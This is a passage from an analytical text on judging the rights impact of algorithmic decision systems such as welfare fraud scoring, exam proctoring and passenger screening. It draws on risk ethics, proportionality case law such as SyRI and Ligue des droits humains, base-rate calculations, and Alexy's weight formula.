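Many errors in statistical software are normal in Smith's sense. If the agency's software matches records by name and date of birth, it will eventually confuse two people who share both, and no engineer will be surprised. Another kind of wrongful stop might happen only if a database fails, the backup is out of date and a caseworker ignores a warning. Even if the two are equally probable, the mix-up of names is the clearer infringement on Smith's account. When assessors estimate the probability of a failure, they can also ask whether it would surprise anyone, because the agency could usually have planned for a failure that would not.

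The test can't settle whether to use the system. Doctors expect cancer screening to alarm some healthy people with false positives, but that alone isn't a reason to abandon it. Smith doesn't reject ordinary probability. He tentatively suggests that normality matters because people seem fully responsible for the normal results of their actions, but less responsible when harm also depends on unusual events outside their knowledge and control.

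### Who carries the risk and who gains

Fairness can conflict with keeping the number of victims low. In one of Hansson's examples, gas is leaking in a chemical factory. A repairman can go in and stop the leak, but he would have a 90% chance of dying. Otherwise the factory has to release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if he goes in and 10 if he doesn't. Hansson argues that a rational decision-maker could still refuse to send him, because sending him would be unfair to him and infringe his rights.

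Expected harm also doesn't account for who benefits. Hansson notes that a polluting factory may bring a country economic gains that outweigh the damage to health, while the people living nearby get all the pollution and little of the money. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), he proposes that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, meaning a right that holds unless something overrides it. Under his proposal, an equitable system of risk-taking can override that right only if the system works to the advantage of the person exposed.

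Road traffic roughly meets this condition, because most people who face danger from cars also benefit from them. The agency's fraud checks meet it less well. Taxpayers gain from lower fraud, but those who don't receive benefits face no risk of losing them by mistake. Recipients may gain too, if the savings help fund their payments, but those with irregular earnings carry most of the risk and get no larger share of the gain. The agency could make the arrangement fairer by using the same software to find people it underpays, many of whom probably have irregular earnings too.

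Nozick discusses a similar idea from the legal scholar Charles Fried, who thinks people would agree to let each other impose ordinary risks of death because everyone gains the same freedom to impose them. Nozick objects that a child who dies from such a risk never gets to use that freedom. Welfare recipients have a related complaint, since being open to investigation doesn't allow them to investigate anyone else.

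Compensation is another way to make a risk fairer. Endörfer, in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, treats it as a compromise for highly beneficial activities that would be very costly to ban. Nozick distinguishes between paying only the people who come to harm and paying everyone exposed to the risk. Suppose each mistaken benefit stop causes €900 of harm beyond the missing payments, and the agency makes ten such mistakes a year:

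- Paying the ten victims in full costs €9,000.
- Paying everyone for their expected harm also costs €9,000, but each person with irregular earnings gets €3.60 and everyone else gets about 5 cents.

Under the second scheme, a family that lost its income would get €3.60 at most, and the agency would have to make 40,000 tiny payments. As Nozick says, a scheme that pays only the victims is far cheaper to run. People exposed to a risk could also pool their payments and give the money to those who are harmed, which leads to the same result. But no scheme can fully compensate a person who dies, and money only partly makes up for the loss of a home. An agency that can afford to pay may also start treating the payments as a running cost and stop looking for the mistakes.

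A low probability of error can help to justify an agency's decision to use the software, but it can't justify keeping money from a family that was entitled to it. The decision should be judged by what the agency could have known beforehand, while compensation depends on what happens. Hansson imagines an engineer who doesn't reinforce a bridge before a heavy transport crosses it, despite a 50% chance of collapse. The bridge holds, but she still made a bad decision. Similarly, an agency that uses untested software and harms nobody has only been lucky. If it tested the software carefully, its decision may have been reasonable, but it still has to correct every payment stopped by mistake.

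### Real risk in human rights law

The European Court of Human Rights uses probability as a threshold in some of its most serious cases. In *Soering v United Kingdom* (1989), the United States wanted Britain to extradite a young German accused of two murders in Virginia. If sentenced to death, he could expect to spend years on death row. The Court ruled that a state may not extradite someone if there are substantial grounds for believing that the person faces a "real risk" of torture or of inhuman or degrading treatment. It found that Soering faced such a risk, so extraditing him would have breached the European Convention on Human Rights.

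Under European human rights law, a state can't deport someone who faces a real risk of torture, even if the torture is less likely than not. In *Saadi v Italy* (2008), Italy wanted to deport a suspected terrorist to Tunisia, where he risked torture. The British government, which intervened in the case, argued that someone so dangerous should have to show that ill-treatment was more likely than not. The European Court of Human Rights rejected that standard and also refused to weigh the risk of torture against the danger he posed to the public. An expected-harm calculation, by contrast, would treat a 20% chance of torture as a fifth as bad as certain torture and weigh it against the benefits of deporting him.

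*Osman v United Kingdom* (1998) applies a threshold to the duty to protect life. A teacher who had become obsessed with a pupil wounded the boy and killed his father. The Court held that the police must take reasonable steps if they know, or ought to know, of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of an identified person from someone's criminal acts. The duty must not put an impossible or disproportionate burden on them, which is one practical answer to the problem of paralysis. The Court found no breach of the right to life, because the evidence didn't show that the police should have recognised such a risk in time.

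All three judgments are based on the danger to particular people, and none expresses the threshold as a percentage, so an average error rate is a poor defence. Suppose the police use software to rank reports of domestic violence, and it wrongly rates only 1% of dangerous cases as "low". If a woman has reported specific death threats, that 1% doesn't excuse officers who ignore her because of a low rating, since they already have information that may show a real and immediate risk. Similarly, if an immigration authority uses software to sort asylum claims, someone must still examine whether each applicant faces torture.

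These thresholds cover only some of the gravest harms, and most mistaken benefit stops fall far below them. For qualified rights, the probability of harm can be one consideration in balancing, as in a formula by the legal theorist Robert Alexy. An assessor should therefore look for threshold cases before calculating averages. If the agency knows that stopping a particular person's benefits would endanger her life, it needs to handle her case individually.

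### What may remain after safeguards

The AI Act requires providers to reduce the residual risk of a high-risk system to an "acceptable" level. Mantelero sees this as typical of early laws on a new technology, which tolerate some side effects for individuals and society in return for the future benefits of innovation. He takes a stricter view of human rights assessments, citing the legal scholar Radu Mares in support. He counts a measure as mitigation only if it makes an infringement less likely, because only making it less severe would mean accepting that some harm to people's rights will remain.

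This rule would catch the abuse if the agency halved the benefits of people suspected of fraud instead of stopping payments completely. Each mistake would be less severe, but the agency would still be taking money from people who are entitled to it. It shouldn't be able to treat the smaller cut as a sufficient safeguard.

But if the rule is applied strictly, continuing to pay people while they appeal doesn't count as an improvement, even though it may save a family from eviction. The Catalan procedure that Mantelero helped design can record this improvement because it also rates gravity and effort.

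Making a mistake less likely also leaves some harm in place. If phone calls reduce the expected number of mistaken benefit stops from ten a year to four, and the mistakes are independent, there is still a 98% chance of at least one in a given year. Families whose benefits are still stopped by mistake suffer as much as they would have without the calls. Preventing a harm is clearly different from accepting a smaller one when a single person is at risk, but in a large system the agency accepts some harm either way.

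The rule doesn't work at all for interferences that are built into the system. The agency is certain to read 40,000 people's records, and it can only make that less likely by scoring fewer people or none. But it can make the scoring less intrusive by using fewer kinds of data. Courts want public bodies to choose such milder measures, so it would be odd for an assessment to ignore them.

Mantelero's distinction still helps separate prevention from damage control. A good entry for the residual risk might read: "After the phone calls, we still expect to stop the benefits of four entitled people a year. We will keep paying anyone who appeals, correct each mistake within three days and compensate the family for its losses. These measures limit the damage but do not make the mistaken stops lawful. We will investigate the cause of each mistake."

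## Testing suitability and necessity

An organisation that knows how often its system goes wrong still has to justify limiting anyone's rights at all. It has to show that the limitation has a legal basis and a legitimate aim, and that it is suitable and necessary, before a court reaches the final weighing in the proportionality test.

### From police powers to software

Prussian administrative courts began to develop the test in the late nineteenth century to control the police. In its Kreuzberg judgment of 1882, the Prussian Higher Administrative Court rejected a police rule that limited the height of buildings around a Berlin monument, because the police only had the power to avert dangers and a blocked view wasn't a danger. Courts later added that the police may not do more than is necessary to avert a danger.

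Germany's Federal Constitutional Court then applied the idea to legislation. In 1958 it struck down a Bavarian law that allowed a new pharmacy only where the area needed one. Bavaria wanted to protect public health, but the Court held that milder rules, such as closer supervision of the trade in medicines, would protect it too.

Courts elsewhere use slightly different versions:

- The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) in Luxembourg tests suitability, necessity and balancing, and allows limits on data protection only where they are strictly necessary.
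- The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg asks whether an interference is "necessary in a democratic society", meaning that it meets a pressing social need and is proportionate. It often runs the steps together and leaves governments some room for their own judgement, called the margin of appreciation.
- Since *R v Oakes* (1986), the Supreme Court of Canada has asked whether the aim is pressing and substantial, whether the measure has a rational connection to it, whether it impairs the right as little as possible, and whether its effects are proportionate.

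*Oakes* concerned an inference much like those that fraud software makes. Police had found David Oakes with a few small vials of hashish oil, and Canadian law presumed that anyone with illegal drugs meant to sell them unless they proved otherwise. The Court accepted the aim of fighting the drug trade but saw no rational connection between having a small amount and dealing in it. A software flag usually only starts an inquiry, whereas this presumption could lead to a conviction. But in both cases the authorities need evidence that the fact they rely on indicates the offence.

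### What the deployer has to show

| Step | What the deployer must show | Useful evidence | Typical failure of an AI deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | An accessible law permits this interference and sets its limits | The text of the law, compared with what the system does | The law covers an older procedure, or the supplier has added a function that it doesn't cover |
| Legitimate aim | The aim is important enough for an interference this serious | Figures on the size of the problem, and records of why the organisation wanted the system | The aim is just "innovation", or staff start using the system for something else |
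| Suitability | The system helps to achieve the aim in practice | Results from real cases, compared with chance | The only figures come from the supplier's tests |
| Necessity | No milder means would work as well | The same measurements for alternatives, including some without AI | Nobody has tested an alternative |

Whoever limits a right bears most of the burden of justifying the limit. In *Oakes*, the Canadian Court required the government to prove its case on the balance of probabilities, that is, to show it was more likely than not. A challenger who says a milder measure would work usually has to offer some supporting facts, which is hard when only the deployer has the data.

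Suppose a public university holds 10,000 remote exams a year and wants webcam software that flags possible cheating. A law that lets it hold exams online doesn't necessarily let it film students' bedrooms. If the software is marketed as reading nervousness from faces, the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition in education rules it out straight away. Reliable exam results are a legitimate aim, and the university should be able to say roughly how much cheating there is.

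### Suitability at the real base rate

The base rate is the share of cases in which what the system looks for is present. Suppliers often test on data with a far higher base rate than occurs in practice. The exam software's supplier used 1,000 recordings and had actors cheat in half of them. The software caught 80% of the cheats and wrongly flagged 5% of the honest candidates. At the university, only 2% of candidates cheat.

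| | Supplier's test | The university |
|---|---|---|
| Exams | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Cheats flagged | 400 of 500 | 160 of 200 |
| Honest candidates flagged | 25 of 500 | 490 of 9,800 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 400 ÷ 425 = 94% | 160 ÷ 650 = 25% |

The software is equally good in both columns, but honest candidates are much more common at the university, so they produce most of the flags. With a base rate *b*, a detection rate *d* and a false alarm rate *f*, the share of correct flags is:

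*bd* ÷ (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

A court would probably still find the software suitable. If the university picked 650 exams at random, it would expect to find 13 cheats among them, and the software finds 160.

Lecturers then have to watch the recordings and decide whom to accuse. If they recognise 120 of the 160 cheats and wrongly accuse 40 honest students, the assessment should use those figures.

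The base rate also needs evidence. A university that examines only flagged exams can't learn how many cheats the software missed, so it also has to examine a random sample. If it finds six cheats in 300 random exams, its best estimate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.7% and 4.3%. The share of correct flags could then be between 10% and 42%, and an assessment should report that range.

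### Ligue des droits humains: five wrong matches out of six

The CJEU's *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) shows how a court handles such figures. Under an EU directive, airlines send their passengers' booking records to a special unit in each member state. Software compares the records with police databases and preset criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. A Belgian human rights organisation challenged the system.

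The CJEU called the interference with privacy and data protection "undeniably" serious because the system continuously checks everyone who flies, whether or not they are suspected of anything. It added that an interference exists even if the passengers suffer no inconvenience. The court also graded the aims by importance, so fighting serious crime can justify a serious interference, but fighting crime in general can't. A police force therefore can't cite terrorism to justify a system that mostly catches petty offenders.

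In 2018 and 2019, at least five out of six people the software flagged turned out to be wrong matches when staff checked them. The Court attributed the errors to unverified data and preset criteria, but many would occur anyway because very few passengers are terrorists or serious criminals.

The Court decided that these errors made the system less suitable but not unsuitable, because the checks had already helped to identify some dangerous passengers. It set no maximum error rate and held that suitability depends essentially on people properly checking the matches afterwards. This is a low bar. At this step the Court relied on the system having found some dangerous passengers, and didn't ask how many of them the police would have found anyway.

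Necessity had more effect. The Court upheld the directive, but only by reading strict limits into it:

- On flights into or out of the EU, authorities may check every passenger, because exempting some groups would let people avoid the checks. On flights within the EU, they may check everyone only in the face of a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable, for a limited time and subject to independent review. Otherwise they must choose particular routes, travel patterns or airports.
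- They may compare the records only with databases of people or objects that authorities are looking for or have under alert.
- The criteria may not discriminate directly or indirectly, and they must include circumstances that count in a passenger's favour. The authorities must review them regularly to reduce the number of wrong matches.
- Staff may pass on a match only if their own check gives grounds for reasonable suspicion.
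- A passenger who faces a decision must be able to understand how the criteria and the program work. A court that reviews the decision must be able to examine both.

*A Directive altered beyond recognition* notes that the Court also let authorities keep ordinary passengers' records for only six months instead of five years.

The most important limit for AI is on self-learning systems. The directive requires "pre-determined" criteria, and the Court held that this excludes machine learning that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. If nobody can tell why a program matched a passenger, staff can't check the match properly and the passenger can't contest it.

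Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law site, calls the exact scope of this prohibition debatable. A model that engineers train once, test and then freeze doesn't change its own criteria, so it may fall outside the wording. But it can be just as opaque as a model that keeps learning, and opacity was one of the Court's main concerns. The ruling interprets only one directive, so it isn't a general ban on public bodies using machine learning.

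### Necessity needs figures for the alternatives

The university can't show that it needs the software by measuring only the software. It has to estimate the same results for other ways of protecting its exams, perhaps from a one-term pilot of each:

| Option | Cheating found or prevented, of 200 cases | Honest students accused | Main intrusion | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webcam software, checked by lecturers | 120 | 40 | Cameras record students at home | €50,000 |
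| Supervised exam hall | 150 | 10 | Staff watch students in a public room | €200,000 |
| New questions that allow notes | 110 | 0 | None beyond an ordinary exam | €60,000 |
| Short interviews after 1,000 random exams | 16 | 5 | Some students have to explain their answers | €15,000 |

The interviews are too weak to replace the software unless they also deter many cheats, which the pilot would have to measure. The exam hall is milder and more effective, so the software fails the necessity test unless the university can explain why the hall isn't a realistic option. The hall costs four times as much, and some students may live too far away to come. German lawyers generally don't treat an alternative as equal if it places a much heavier burden on public funds or on other people. Some extra cost isn't enough to rule out an alternative, since otherwise the cheapest system would always count as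 necessary.

The new questions are the hard case because they are slightly less effective than the software but don't require anyone to film a bedroom. FRA's *CJEU Case C-61/22 / Judgment* (2024), a page by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, reproduces the current EU test, under which a milder alternative rules out a measure only if the alternative could reasonably achieve the aim "in an equally effective manner". On a strict reading, 110 isn't equal to 120, so the new questions don't rule out the software.

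The CJEU took a fairly strict view in that case, which concerned an EU rule that identity cards must contain two fingerprints. The German court that referred the case doubted that they were necessary. Authorities had detected only 38,870 fraudulent cards between 2013 and 2017, and the rule could affect up to 370 million people, or about 9,500 for each card. The CJEU nevertheless accepted the fingerprints. In its press release, which Avukati reproduces, the Court explained that a facial image alone is less effective because age, illness or surgery can change a face. (It declared the regulation invalid because legislators had used the wrong treaty article, but left it in force for a limited time so that they could replace it.)

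This reasoning makes it hard for a milder measure to qualify as an alternative, because more data usually makes a system at least slightly more effective. The Supreme Court of Canada tried to avoid the problem in *Alberta v Hutterian Brethren* (2009). Alberta required a photograph on every driving licence and ran the pictures through facial recognition to prevent identity theft. Members of a religious community believed their faith forbade them to be photographed. The Court said "equally effective" shouldn't be taken to an impractical extreme, and that an alternative can qualify if it protects the government's goal sufficiently. It still upheld the requirement by four votes to three.

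The Canadian Court also warned against stating an aim so precisely that no alternative can meet it. Only surveillance of remote exams can meet the aim "to detect suspicious behaviour during remote exams", whereas the aim "to ensure that grades reflect what students know" requires the university to consider all four options. A reviewer can spot this problem by checking whether the stated aim mentions the system or what it does. An aim can also be too vague, like "better education", which almost any measure helps a little.

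An internal assessment does better to record how much less effective each milder option would be than to argue about whether it is "equally" effective. The university would then have to explain, in the final weighing, why detecting ten more cases of cheating justifies 10,000 recordings.

### SyRI: a model that nobody could check

The Hague District Court ruled against the Dutch government in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), although no one had proved that the government's system worked badly. SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie*, was designed to find fraud with benefits, allowances and taxes. Public bodies could pool 17 categories of personal data, including data on work, taxes, housing and property. A risk model gave points for certain indicators. A human checked those who scored above a threshold, and the ministry could then issue "risk reports"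 on people worth investigating. The authorities had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts.

Civil society groups and a trade union sued, relying on the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The government won several of the early arguments:

- It cited €153 million in social security fraud and between half a billion and a billion euros in welfare fraud. Nobody disputed these figures, and the court accepted that the aim was pressing.
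- The claimants said that the projects had achieved nothing. The court replied that Article 8 doesn't require a government to establish an instrument's actual effectiveness beforehand.
- They also proposed stricter checks when people first apply for benefits. The court found too little evidence that such checks would make SyRI unnecessary.

The government had refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could adapt their behaviour to avoid detection. It told the court that SyRI was a simple decision tree with validated indicators. The judges couldn't check either claim. They provisionally assumed that SyRI didn't currently use deep learning, but noted that the law allowed it.

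The government explained that rarer indicators earned more points, but a rare circumstance isn't necessarily suspicious. Without evidence of how the indicators had been tested, nobody could tell whether they pointed to fraud. The court also saw a risk that SyRI would link people to fraud because of low income or a migration background, and it couldn't tell whether the safeguards prevented this. People weren't automatically told about a risk report, and even those who found out would have had difficulty defending themselves against a secret model.

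No one independent had reviewed a whole project in advance either. Each public body judged for itself whether its data were necessary, and the national steering group that gave advice consisted of bodies with an interest in catching fraud. The court concluded that the law didn't strike a fair balance, and it deprived the SyRI provisions of binding effect. It didn't order the government to publish the model, and it suggested that other legal safeguards might compensate for some secrecy. The most useful safeguard would probably be an independent reviewer with full access to the model.

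One court upheld the passenger data system even though most of its matches were wrong, and another ruled against SyRI without seeing an error rate. The cases aren't fully comparable, since fighting terrorism is a more important aim than fighting benefit fraud and the courts applied different treaties. But a deployer who publishes a high error rate and explains how staff catch the errors is probably in a better position than one who asks a court to trust a secret model.

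The Hague court accepted that the government had some margin of appreciation, which helped the government on the aim, effectiveness and alternatives. Courts show this restraint partly because elected legislators should make political choices. An organisation assessing its own system doesn't have that reason for restraint, so it should demand evidence of effectiveness even where a court might not.

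### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The SyRI judgment is final because the government didn't appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the claimants. A new Dutch law on data sharing took effect on 1 March 2025, according to the official gazette, Staatsblad (2025). The Dutch IT magazine Computable reports that the law covers four partnerships in health care, criminal justice and public administration, and specifies what information they may share and for what purpose. People also receive a notice when organisations exchange their data. The notice remedies one of SyRI's faults, but it doesn't allow anyone to check a risk model. The trade union from the SyRI case was among the law's opponents.

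The CJEU has since held, in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-371/24* (2026), that suspicion of an offence isn't enough to justify collecting a person's biometric data. Police must decide in each case whether collection is strictly necessary and give clear reasons, however brief. The case concerned a man in Paris whom police had detained over a demonstration. He refused to give his fingerprints or be photographed, and a court fined him €300 for the refusal although it acquitted him of the offence behind the request. Under this ruling, a force that feeds every suspect's face into a recognition system can't defend the practice by showing that it solves more crimes on average. The ruling applies to sensitive data in criminal investigations, so it doesn't require an individual decision for every record that a public body processes.

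The organisation that brought the passenger data case has also challenged ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation system for visitors who don't need a visa. eucrim's *Case C-846/25* lists screening by AI without predefined criteria among the issues that Belgium's Constitutional Court has referred to the CJEU. The ruling could clarify how far the limits on self-learning systems extend.

Governments are planning and testing new systems. Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, criticises German bills that would let two federal police forces analyse data automatically. She argues that the bills don't stop officers from searching everyone's data to find a few suspects, and leave questions about discrimination, human control and legal remedies unanswered. *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Britain's welfare department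 is testing a model that picks Universal Credit claims for review, and that the department says staff will make all the decisions. SyRI also included a human check, but the Dutch court considered it insufficient because the final selection remained secret. That judgment doesn't bind British courts, but the same Article 8 applies in Britain.

### Private deployers

The test applies less strongly to companies because it developed as a limit on the state. *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey et al., 2025) states that most Charter rights have no direct effect unless other legislation, such as data protection or discrimination law, protects them. This is a little too sweeping, because in *Egenberger* (2018) the CJEU held that a job applicant could rely directly on the Charter's ban on religious discrimination in a claim against a church employer.

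Data protection law and equality law contain much of the test. A company that relies on its "legitimate interests" under the GDPR must show that it needs the data for those interests and that the person's interests don't override them. Under EU equality law, an employer whose hiring software puts older applicants at a particular disadvantage must show that it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. But the aim can be commercial, so a company doesn't need a public interest comparable to fighting crime. Where no such law protects a right, a company may never have to justify its system in this way.

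Credit scoring shows that necessity can still restrict a private business. Janal (2026), in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, refers to three CJEU rulings from 2023 and 2025 that limited what private credit agencies may do and strengthened people's right to information. In one case, the German agency SCHUFA had kept records of people's release from their debts for three years, although the public insolvency register deleted them after six months. The CJEU held that the agency couldn't keep the records longer than the register did.

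In October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected SCHUFA's argument that trade secrecy generally protects its scoring method. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the agency must explain how it weighs each type of data, and that a court in Dresden has to rehear four cases. Such an explanation helps a person challenge their own score. To test necessity, they would also need to know how often the scores are wrong and whether a lender could predict defaults equally well with less data, and the explanation covers neither.

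## Balancing: can rights and benefits be weighed on one scale?

The last step of the proportionality test is balancing, which means deciding whether a measure's benefits justify the harm it does. A measure that is suitable and necessary can still fail this step. Suppose the university has no exam hall, so it has to choose between the webcam software and new questions that allow notes. The software deals with ten more cases of cheating a year and costs €10,000 less. But with the software, cameras film students at home during 10,000 exams, and lecturers accuse 40 honest students of cheating.

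Rights and benefits have no common unit, so a court that weighs them against each other faces much the same difficulty as an assessor trying to add up harms to different rights. In a 1988 opinion, US Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia compared such balancing to judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy".

### Alexy's Weight Formula

The German legal theorist Robert Alexy developed the best-known defence of balancing. Its core is his Law of Balancing: the more a measure harms one right or principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, illustrates it with a case in which the satirical magazine *Titanic* called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A lower court ordered the magazine to pay him 12,000 marks.

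Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered the award a serious interference with freedom of expression, because it could discourage the magazine from publishing satire. "Born murderer" was part of a running joke about people's names, so the harm to the officer was moderate at most and didn't justify damages. "Cripple" was humiliating and did him serious harm, so the Court accepted damages for that word.

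The Court rated the importance of protecting the officer by asking what he would suffer if the magazine didn't have to pay. Alexy generalises this into a comparison between the interference a measure causes and the interference that would occur without it. The university should therefore rate the harm of ten more undetected cases of cheating a year, which is what fair grading would suffer if the university used the new questions instead. Rating the importance of "the integrity of our degrees" would greatly overstate what is at stake.

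Alexy expresses the comparison as a formula:

W = (I₁ × W₁ × R₁) ÷ (I₂ × W₂ × R₂)

The terms numbered 1 belong to the right that the measure limits, and those numbered 2 to the competing right or public aim.

| Term | Meaning | Values |
|---|---|---|
| I, intensity | How seriously the measure interferes with the right, or how seriously the aim would suffer without the measure | Light 1, moderate 2, serious 4 |
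| W₁ and W₂, abstract weight | How important the right or aim is apart from this case, so that life, for example, outweighs a general freedom to do as one likes | 1, 2 or 4; equal weights cancel out |
| R, reliability | How well the evidence supports the assumed effects | Reliable 1, plausible ½, not evidently false ¼ |

The right prevails if W is above 1, and the competing aim prevails if W is below 1. If W is exactly 1, there is a stalemate and the legislature may choose either.

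Suppose some students have tics that the exam software mistakes for cheating, and the students' union says that this drives them out of their courses. That would be a serious interference with equal treatment (4), but the union has only a few reports, so the evidence is plausible (½). The benefit to fair grading is moderate (2) and well documented (1). With equal abstract weights, the result is:

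(4 × ½) ÷ (2 × 1) = 1

This is a stalemate. If a proper survey confirms the union's reports, R₁ rises to 1, W rises to 2, and the right prevails.

The formula can also be used to infer what a court must have assumed to reach its judgment. When the Constitutional Court upheld Germany's ban on cannabis, it considered the legislature's assumptions about the ban's benefits only plausible. Even if the danger to public health was serious, the denominator could therefore be at most 4 × ½ = 2. Because the interference with personal freedom was certain, the ban could be constitutional only if that interference was no more than moderate. Alexy derives this assumption from the judgment, so the calculation can't show that it was right.

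### Reliable evidence and likely harm

R is the closest term in the formula to the likelihood in a risk score, but it measures how reliable the evidence is. The university might know from years of records that 0.4% of honest candidates are falsely accused. The likelihood is then low and the evidence fully reliable. If the university has never checked, the evidence is weak whether the true rate is 0.4% or 10%.

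A risk score also applies likelihood only to the harm. Alexy rates the evidence on both sides, so weak evidence of a benefit gives the right more relative weight. If the university had only plausible evidence that its software improves grading, the stalemate over the students with tics would become (4 × ½) ÷ (2 × ½) = 2, in the students' favor. This is an advantage over a risk matrix, which leaves out untested claims of benefit.

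However, the formula has no separate variable for a known probability. If an assessor is certain that 0.4% of candidates will face a false accusation, Alexy gives no rule for whether to rate the accusation itself, which may be serious, or the small chance of it, which may be light.

As with a risk score, an organisation can also benefit from not investigating harm. As long as the university doesn't survey its students, R₁ stays at ½ and the stalemate remains. Alexy's second Law of Balancing suggests a better approach. The more heavily an interference with a right weighs, the more certainty it requires from whoever limits that right. A deployer should therefore discount its benefits when the evidence for them is weak, but it should not discount a serious harm that it could have investigated and didn't. For built-in interferences, such as filming people at home, R₁ is 1.

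### Whether the numbers mean anything

Light, moderate and serious are ordinal ratings, so multiplying them raises the same problem as in a risk matrix. Petersen (2020), in *Alexy and the "German" Model of Proportionality*, objects that the values 1, 2 and 4 are arbitrary, and that 1, 10 and 15 could have been used just as well. The case of the students with tics shows what difference the choice of values makes. Every row uses the same judgements and changes only the numbers for light, moderate and serious.

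| Numbers | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 | (4 × ½) ÷ (2 × 1) = 1 | Stalemate |
| 1, 10, 15 | (15 × ½) ÷ (10 × 1) = 0.75 | The software prevails |
| 1, 2, 10 | (10 × ½) ÷ (2 × 1) = 2.5 | The students prevail |

When both sides have equal abstract weights and equally strong evidence, the side with the higher intensity rating always wins, whatever numbers are assigned to the ratings, so no formula is needed. The arithmetic matters only when the side with the higher intensity has weaker evidence or a lower abstract weight, and then the result depends on numbers that nobody can justify.

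Alexy doubles the value at each level because he thinks rights gain force faster than the interference with them grows. He tests this on a finer scale with nine levels, from 1 to 256. Life imprisonment for dropping a cigar stub would be a very serious interference for a trivial reason, and a result of 256 reflects that absurdity better than a difference of 8 on a scale from 1 to 9. The example supports a steeply rising scale, but it doesn't show that the values should double rather than triple.

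Alexy also denies that he is measuring anything. In his view, intensities can't be placed on a continuous scale from 0 to 1, and the formula is only analogous to a quotient. In his *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality*, each number represents a statement, such as "the interference with the freedom of expression is serious", which somebody has to support with arguments. *Una vez más*, a critique in Spanish, accepts his two laws of balancing but not their mathematical form. It treats the laws as limits on a decision-maker's discretion, whereas the formula turns them into rules about which side to prefer.

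Used in that more modest way, the formula is a decent checklist. The university has to state how seriously the filming interferes with people's rights, what it would lose by not filming, and how good its evidence is for both. It should then argue from those statements without doing the division.

### Incommensurable is not the same as incomparable

Two things are incommensurable if they share no common scale, and incomparable if nothing true can be said about which is better or whether they are equally good. The philosopher Ruth Chang insists on this distinction because people often assume that things without a common scale can't be compared. A brilliant composer and a hopeless painter share no unit of talent, yet the composer is plainly more creative. Likewise, no one needs a common unit to see that filming every student's bedroom for a term to catch one cheat would be wrong.

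Joseph Raz, another philosopher, uses "incommensurable" for what Chang calls incomparable. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he describes a sign that two options are incomparable. Suppose the welfare agency can check for fraud by reading everyone's bank data (plan A) or by visiting more homes (plan B), and neither plan seems better. The agency then improves plan A slightly by deleting the bank data a week earlier. The new plan A is better than the old one, but it still doesn't seem better than plan B.

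If plans A and B had been equally good, any improvement to A would have made it the better plan. But A could be improved without becoming better than B, so the two were not equal, although neither was better. Raz concludes that they can't be compared. Chang thinks they can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

Either view causes trouble for a numerical score. If plans A and B both score 6 for harm, the improved plan A must score less than 6, which ranks it above plan B. A numerical score therefore can't represent the judgement that the improved plan A is no better than plan B. Coarse bands work better because all three plans can be rated "high", but the agency then has to choose among them for reasons the rating doesn't include.

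The legal scholar Virgílio Afonso da Silva defends balancing along similar lines in *Comparing the Incommensurable* (2011). He argues that judges compare a particular loss of privacy with a particular gain in security, or the reverse, which is often possible. They don't have to compare privacy with security in general. Jeremy Waldron argues in *Fake Incommensurability* (1994) that many claims of incommensurability are really claims of priority. For example, someone who says no amount of money can justify torture has compared the two and ranked them.

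Alexy replies that the two sides of a case can be compared on a rough scale as long as both matter from a common point of view, that of the constitution. He thinks apparent incommensurability is only disagreement about what the constitution requires. This explains how judges can argue sensibly about such cases, but it doesn't show that every argument has a right answer, since two judges might agree on all the facts and precedents and still rate the filming differently.

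Timothy Endicott takes incommensurability in law seriously, and points out that courts also face it in much less controversial fields. Petersen cites Endicott's examples from labour, tort and criminal law, and adds that a legislature regulating abortion has to choose between values with no common measure. The lack of a common scale is therefore a poor reason to give up weighing, though it does justify distrusting a precise result. The economist Munda similarly argues that, in public policy, different measures belong to different objectives and one unit can't represent them all.

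These replies only partly help with risk scoring. Comparisons can often supply the ranking that a risk matrix needs, but nothing in Chang, da Silva or Waldron establishes how far apart the ranked items are, which is needed to calculate expected harm.

### Whether weighing weakens rights

Some critics would object to balancing even if a perfect scale existed. Alexy (2003), in *Constitutional Rights, Balancing, and Rationality*, quotes the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who warned that a "fire wall" collapses once courts treat rights as values to be weighed against policies. On this view, a right should settle the matter rather than merely count for something, as a value does. The legal scholar Grégoire Webber similarly argues that if a right protects people only after a court has weighed it, having the right settles very little.

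Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, described rights as trumps over collective goals. If students have a right not to be filmed at home, the university can't override it just because filming would make people slightly better off on average. But Dworkin allowed exceptions to protect other people's rights, to prevent a catastrophe, or to obtain a clear and major public benefit. Deciding whether a benefit is major enough looks a lot like weighing it against the right, with a high threshold for overriding the right.

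His distinction helps a reviewer check an organisation's reasons, because organisations tend to describe their own goals as other people's rights. The university might, for example, describe saving €10,000 a year as protecting honest students' right to fair treatment. Protecting that right may also be a real reason, but then the university has to show that the ten extra cases of cheating would disadvantage honest students, for instance because it grades students against each other.

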